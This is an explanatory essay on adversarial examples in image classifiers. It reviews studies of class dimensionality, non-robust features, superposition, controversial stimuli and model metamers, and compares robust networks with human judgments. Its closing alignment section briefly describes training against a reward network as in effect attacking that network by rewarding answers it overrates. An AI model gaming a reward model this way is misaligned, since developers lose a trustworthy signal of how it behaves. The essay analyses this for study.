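On ImageNet, the images that an ordinary ResNet-50 assigns to each class fill more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while natural photographs of a class fill about 20. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, gave similar results. The set of images it matched to a string of random letters was as large as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

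Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks classify exponentially more images as cats than people do. They call this exponential misalignment and think it is why adversarial examples exist.

A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the ordinary network's "cats", at 3,060, were almost exactly as varied as the noise they started from. This is presumably because a tiny change to any noise image was enough to make the network classify it as a cat. The result is striking, but it is close to being the fragility that the researchers wanted to explain, and it is weaker evidence about cats than it seems. Samples that started from plain grey or from photographs might have given a very different number.

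Salvatore and colleagues estimated dimension and inferred the difference in volume from it. But a set can spread out in every direction and still occupy a negligible share of the space's volume, as a cloud of thin threads would.

### Why a larger class lies closer to every image

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues used a toy model in which a class is an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

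$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In each of the $D-d$ directions in which the class has no width, nothing can close that gap. In the other $d$ directions the class extends towards the image, and the gap disappears if the class is wide enough.

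A class with 10 dimensions lies at a squared distance of about 3,062/6, or 510, from a random image. Two random images lie at a squared distance of about 512 from each other, so the class is hardly closer than a single point would be. In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance fell steadily as they added dimensions and reached about 50 when the class had all 3,072.

The number of dimensions alone cannot produce this drop, because a class must also be wide to come near every image. The simulated ellipsoids had radii between 6 and 30, which the researchers chose to match the estimated volume of an ordinary network's class. For a class with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of only 1, the formula would give a squared distance of about 468.

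Even the full ellipsoid is too far away to explain real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7.1, but the usual budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows at most 1.74. In real networks, however, Salvatore and colleagues found that squared distances fell from about 600 for the classes with the fewest dimensions towards zero for those with the most. They measured most of these distances from noise images, but distances from photographs to one class, trucks, followed the same pattern and were slightly shorter.

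### Eighteen networks and the question of cause

If excess dimensions cause fragility, robust networks should have classes with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that classes clearly tended to have fewer dimensions in networks with higher robust accuracy, though they give no correlation coefficient. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimensions of its classes. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

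This test is less independent than it looks, because a robust network by definition changes its answer slowly as an image changes. The search therefore has to alter a noise image a lot before the network becomes confident. Larger changes towards the same class leave less of the original random variation, which lowers the participation ratio. Robust accuracy and dimension may both reflect this slowness, without either causing the other.

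The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about test photographs they classify correctly, but robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident. Many real photographs of cats must therefore fall outside a robust network's perceptual manifold for cats. Samples from robust networks have unusually high confidence for those networks, unlike samples from ordinary networks, and this difference alone could make the robust networks' sets look smaller.

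To test whether smaller classes cause robustness, one could train a network to have smaller classes, without training it on attacks, and see whether it withstands an adaptive attack. Salvatore and colleagues report no such experiment. One of their networks has a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its classes have participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, far above the dimension of natural photographs, so considerable robustness is evidently possible without a large reduction in dimension. The remaining 57 points may require smaller classes, as Salvatore and colleagues believe.

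The samples' appearance is more encouraging for their view. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the three smallest classes, with ratios of 80 to 140, looked recognisably like a deer, a dog and a horse, while most samples from larger classes looked like noise. But even in the most robust networks, the dimensions along which samples varied, though fewer, matched those of natural photographs little better than chance.

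### What people would accept as a cat

Nobody can follow the gradient of a person's confidence, so Salvatore and colleagues used natural photographs to stand for the human perceptual manifold. Photographs are a small part of what people recognise, since people also see cats in drawings, in badly exposed snapshots and through static. Strictly speaking, the set of images that people recognise as cats has some width in all 3,072 directions, because people still see a cat after a slight change to any value in the picture.

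Width that slight barely affects the participation ratio, but larger changes can. Suppose we shrink each photograph of a cat to fill the middle quarter of a CIFAR-10 picture and fill the rest with random static. If the shrunken photographs still have a ratio of 10 and typical contrast, the whole pictures have a ratio of about 230, close to the figure for the most robust networks. People would presumably still recognise many of the cats, especially in larger pictures.

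The same calculation for ImageNet-sized pictures gives about 500, still far below 130,000. Natural photographs are therefore enough to show that an ordinary network accepts a far wider range of images than people do, since people don't see a cat in nearly every patch of static. But because photographs alone can't show how far the most robust networks still are from people, researchers also need to compare how people and networks classify the same pictures.

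### Features that people do not use

Other explanations of fragility lead to different expectations about robust networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced fragility to "non-robust features", which are patterns in the data that help predict the correct class but that people cannot interpret and small changes can reverse. The weak features in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues are a simple example. Each is nearly useless alone, but together they are reliable.

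To show that such patterns exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training pictures to make a network give a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network with that wrong label as the correct answer. To a person, the new training set would show dogs labelled as cats, but the new network still classified ordinary, correctly labelled pictures well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify cats in real pictures.

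In one version of the experiment, the wrong labels were random, so the visible animal gave no clue to the label. In another, the visible animal also predicted the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would have failed on ordinary pictures. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), the second version shows that networks can learn non-robust features even when the robust features in the same pictures point to a different class. The paper adds that some adversarial examples, which it calls "adversarial bugs", do not use such features and are instead blind spots in one particular set of weights.

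On this account, an ordinary network uses its data sensibly, and training it only for accuracy would not lead it to rely on the same features as people. Engineers have to add the human preference for certain features separately, and they should expect to lose some accuracy when this keeps the network from using real evidence. Adversarial training imposes only part of that preference. It discourages features that a small perturbation can reverse, but a feature can survive small perturbations and still mean nothing to a person.

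Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting these features gives up on making machine vision work like human vision. They also argue that non-robust features cannot explain why a robust network's whole perceptual manifold shrinks. This second objection is weak, because if thousands of faint features count towards "cat", a slight change will make the network classify any patch of noise as a cat. Without those features, the search has to add something stronger to every sample, which would make the samples more alike. The two explanations may describe the same change in different terms.

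### Too many features for the available space

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do this because only a few features are present in any one picture. The directions that represent different features overlap, so activity in one produces a little false activity in others.

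Suppose a "beak" feature overlaps with 100 other features, each of which adds a tenth of its own activity to the beak feature. A normal picture might fully activate three of the others, adding 0.3, which the network can learn to ignore by setting a threshold of, say, 0.5. An attacker who raises all 100 features by just 0.1 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, which is above the threshold, so the network detects a beak. As in the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, many small effects that would usually cancel or stay small add up in the same direction.

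Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. When features appeared more rarely, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable to attack. Similar networks trained on attacked inputs packed in fewer. The number of features packed in and the vulnerability to attack therefore seem to affect each other, at least in these toy networks. However, vulnerability dipped at one arrangement, where features lie along the same line but point in opposite directions.

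Evidence from a real image network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, on ordinary and robust versions of ResNet18. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. PGD perturbations also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But nobody has a way to reduce superposition in a real network without changing anything else, so the researchers could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust.

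If superposition is the main cause, a robust network has to represent fewer features than a less robust one of the same size. A larger network could make up for this loss, which fits the gains from size in adversarial training. Less overlap might also make a network's features easier for people to interpret, but it would not make the network combine them as people do. A network could represent beaks and wings without any overlap and still disagree with people about which pictures show a bird.

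None of these explanations implies that a robust network will draw the boundary between two classes where people do. Salvatore and colleagues come closest, since they expect classes of the right size to go with human-like perception, but they think the right size is necessary for robustness, not that it guarantees the network will agree with people.

### Pictures on which two models disagree

Most photographs reveal little about these boundaries, because any two accurate classifiers give them the same labels. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial Stimuli*, addressed this by making pictures on which models disagree. For models A and B and, for example, the digits 7 and 3, they gave each image a score:

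$$\min\{p_A(7),\ 1-p_A(3),\ p_B(3),\ 1-p_B(7)\}$$

Starting from noise, the researchers changed an image to raise a score that is high only if model A detects a 7 but not a 3 while model B detects a 3 but not a 7. A person can't agree with both models about the resulting controversial stimulus, so any answer counts against at least one of them. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, controversial stimuli don't require researchers to assume a correct label.

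Thirty people viewed 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones in a test comparing nine models of handwritten digits. They rated how likely each digit was to be present, and could give every digit a low rating if they saw none. When both models in a pair were discriminative, meaning they learn only to label images, the images mostly looked meaningless to people, which counted against both models. Even a discriminative model that had also trained on pictures without digits found digits in images that people could not recognise.

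On digits, a generative model best predicted people's answers. It learned what each digit tends to look like, then classified an image by finding which digit best accounted for it. A patch of static fits no digit well, so this kind of model can reject it. On CIFAR-10, the best model combined generative and discriminative approaches, but neither this model nor the one for digits fully predicted people's answers.

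Adversarial training also helped somewhat in this test. Some images were designed to make a robust digit model, trained under an L2 budget, disagree with another discriminative model. These images contained traces of recognisable digits, which usually matched the robust model's answer. Reznik and colleagues likewise report that people tended to agree with the robust model when the other model was not robust. When both models were robust, the images were often unrecognisable.

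### Four robust classifiers and sixty people

An unrecognisable image shows that a network's classes are too broad, but not whether the network separates lions from retrievers in the same way people do. Testing that requires pictures that contain objects, so Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from 128 numbers and a choice of ImageNet class. They searched over these numbers and over a mixture of two classes, rather than changing pixels, to find a picture that one classifier confidently put in the first class and another confidently put in the second.

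The search is an evolutionary method that tries a batch of settings, keeps those that work best and then tries others close to them. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking could not distort it.

The researchers chose four strong adversarially trained classifiers, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). They used eight classes, including golden retriever, lion, race car and garbage truck. Three pictures for each combination of the six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs gave 1,008 controversial stimuli.

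Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, with ten people judging each picture. They chose between the two classes the classifiers had given and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four classifiers | Made to set it against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same | 85.0–86.8% |
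| One of the four classifiers | Made with two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 further robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

On the pictures made to challenge it, each classifier did no better at matching people's choices than guessing, which would give 50%. This was also true of pictures that people found clear. The classifiers matched people 45% to 55% of the time when all ten people agreed, and 48% to 53% of the time when people said they were certain. On a measure that also took account of confidence, the two convolutional classifiers agreed weakly with people.

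### How much the selection explains

The researchers kept only pictures on which the two classifiers in a pair chose different classes. A person always agrees with exactly one of them, so the two agreement scores for each pair add up to 100%. Because all four classifiers appear in the same number of pairs, the four scores average 50%, as they would whatever people saw. This average doesn't show how often robust networks agree with people, because it would be the same if all four agreed with people on nearly all the pictures that were left out.

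The selection did not determine how the scores would divide. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one of the classifiers and varied as much as real people's do. That classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%, even on the pictures made to challenge it, and the others necessarily scored lower. In the real data, people agreed with each classifier in a pair between 42.1% and 57.9% of the time, and none of the six splits differed reliably from an even one. None of the four robust classifiers was therefore clearly closer to people than the others, and none had human-like boundaries on these pictures.

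The comparison also favours people, because the search could target each classifier's weaknesses but not those of a particular person. Two people might also give different answers half the time on pictures designed to make them disagree.

The 17 additional classifiers give a fairer comparison because the researchers did not use them to make or choose the pictures. Their average agreement with people was 67.3%, which is 17.3 points above guessing. This is a little over half the margin for two people, whose agreement is 31.3 points above guessing. The best of the 17 scored 73.2%.

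Even here, the selection of pictures has some effect on the result. Robust classifiers disagree on all 1,008 pictures, and other classifiers with similar designs and training may also have trouble with them. The gap would be much smaller on randomly chosen photographs. The experiment shows that people largely agree on many pictures where robust classifiers do not match their judgments, but not how often such pictures occur in ordinary use.

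Pairs of the 17 classifiers agreed only 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as a classifier agreed with a person. So the robust classifiers don't seem to share one alternative way of sorting pictures. Where one differs from people, it often differs from the other classifiers too.

The researchers found no reliable relationship between a classifier's robustness and its agreement with people. Robustness, measured as accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, ranged from 42% to 64%. With only 17 classifiers, they could have missed a moderate relationship. They also tested no ordinary networks, so their results do not contradict the evidence from digits that adversarial training brings an ordinary network somewhat closer to people.

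This is compatible with the classifiers' training. Adversarial training gives no direct guidance on where to separate classes beyond a small distance from each training photograph, and most of the boundary between lions and retrievers lies farther away than that.

### Pictures that a network treats as identical

Networks can also be compared with people by which differences between images each fails to detect. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Like Harrington and Deza, they adjusted a noise image until one stage of a network responded to it almost as it did to a photograph. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. Every later stage of the network then responds alike to the two images, so the network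 gives them the same label.

If the network discards only what people ignore when naming an object, people should be able to name the object in the metamer. Participants assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Metamers made from early stages resemble the original photograph, and participants could usually name the object in them. They did little better than guessing on metamers made from the late stages of ten ordinarily trained networks. Networks that learned without labels and those trained to rely less on texture had the same problem.

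Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognise, although still harder than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not.

Across 26 visual networks, the more robust ones tended to have more recognisable metamers (correlation coefficient 0.73). Most of that correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the coefficient was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two other networks, a small VOneNet and one designed to avoid distortions when it shrinks an image, were about equally robust, but people recognised the second network's metamers much more often.

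These results match those of Reznik and colleagues on a different task. Adversarial training moves a network towards human perception, but the network's robust accuracy is a poor guide to how far it has moved. Salvatore and colleagues' trend across 18 networks seems to conflict with this, since the most robust networks produced the most recognisable samples. However, they judged a small number of samples by eye, whereas the other two teams measured people's answers.

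Other networks failed to recognize much the same metamers as people did. This suggests that a network's late stages ignore differences that matter to people and to most other networks. Feather and colleagues think that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. They could not check whether individual people also have peculiarities, because making a metamer for a person would require access to the activity of that person's visual system.

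A network could pass the test without seeing as people do. One that only copied its input from stage to stage would produce perfect metamers but could not recognise anything.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack by making large changes to a picture while keeping the network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified every altered picture correctly, with almost full confidence, under changes with an L2 length of 16, about nine times the maximum under the usual 8/255 budget. A separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the same pictures. Random noise of the same length lowered the second network's accuracy even further, so the altered pictures had kept some of what made them recognisable. The first network's result is the odd one, because neither its accuracy nor its confidence reflected that the pictures had become harder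 to recognise.

Adversarial training did not reduce this effect in a network with 45% robust accuracy. This fits the large classes that Salvatore and colleagues found in a network with similar robustness. Only five people took part in Borji's pilot, so the evidence about people is thin, but what they saw suggested the same conclusion. The robust digit classifiers that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested were also too insensitive to changes in the image.

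### Adversarial examples and AI alignment

Salvatore and colleagues draw a wider conclusion about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. They call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception" and hope that a solution would suggest ways to solve alignment. They also take the slow progress so far as a warning that if engineers cannot make a network recognise cats correctly across all possible pictures, they may find it harder still to make a system behave well across all possible pictures and texts.

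Both problems do require developers to convey human judgement through examples. Fort points out that nobody can write down how people recognise objects, and the same applies to how they judge actions. In either case, a system can pass every ordinary test and still fail on inputs that the tests almost never include. This has been measured in vision, where one network classifies 95% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but none under attack. Salvatore and colleagues expect that language models similarly accept vast numbers of meaningless word sequences that people would reject.

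A search for such inputs can happen without malicious intent. Developers often train a model to give answers that another network rates highly. This training also rewards answers that the second network overrates, so it can act as an attack on that network.

But the comparison leaves out much of what makes alignment difficult. People mostly agree about what a photograph shows, which gives researchers an answer to check against, but they agree much less about values. Seeing things wrongly is also a different fault from having a harmful aim. A system could recognise every object as people do and still use that knowledge against their wishes. A system with imperfect vision could be safe if it asked before acting on a doubtful picture. Solving adversarial examples would therefore not be enough to solve alignment, and Salvatore and colleagues offer no evidence that it is necessary.

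Their use of "misalignment" for both problems makes the link seem closer than it is. They measured one kind, in which networks accept images that vary in more directions than photographs do. Reznik and colleagues measured a second kind, disagreement about labels. A third kind is a conflict between a system's goals and people's, and evidence of the first kind is not evidence of this one.

The better-supported parallel is about measurement. Researchers began using robust accuracy as a practical substitute for seeing as people do, and they have raised it a long way. But among robust ImageNet classifiers, higher robust accuracy did not bring closer agreement with people, and researchers learned this only by asking people. A benchmark for the behaviour of AI systems could fail in the same way if systems improve on the cases it covers but their scores are of little use for predicting how they act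 elsewhere.
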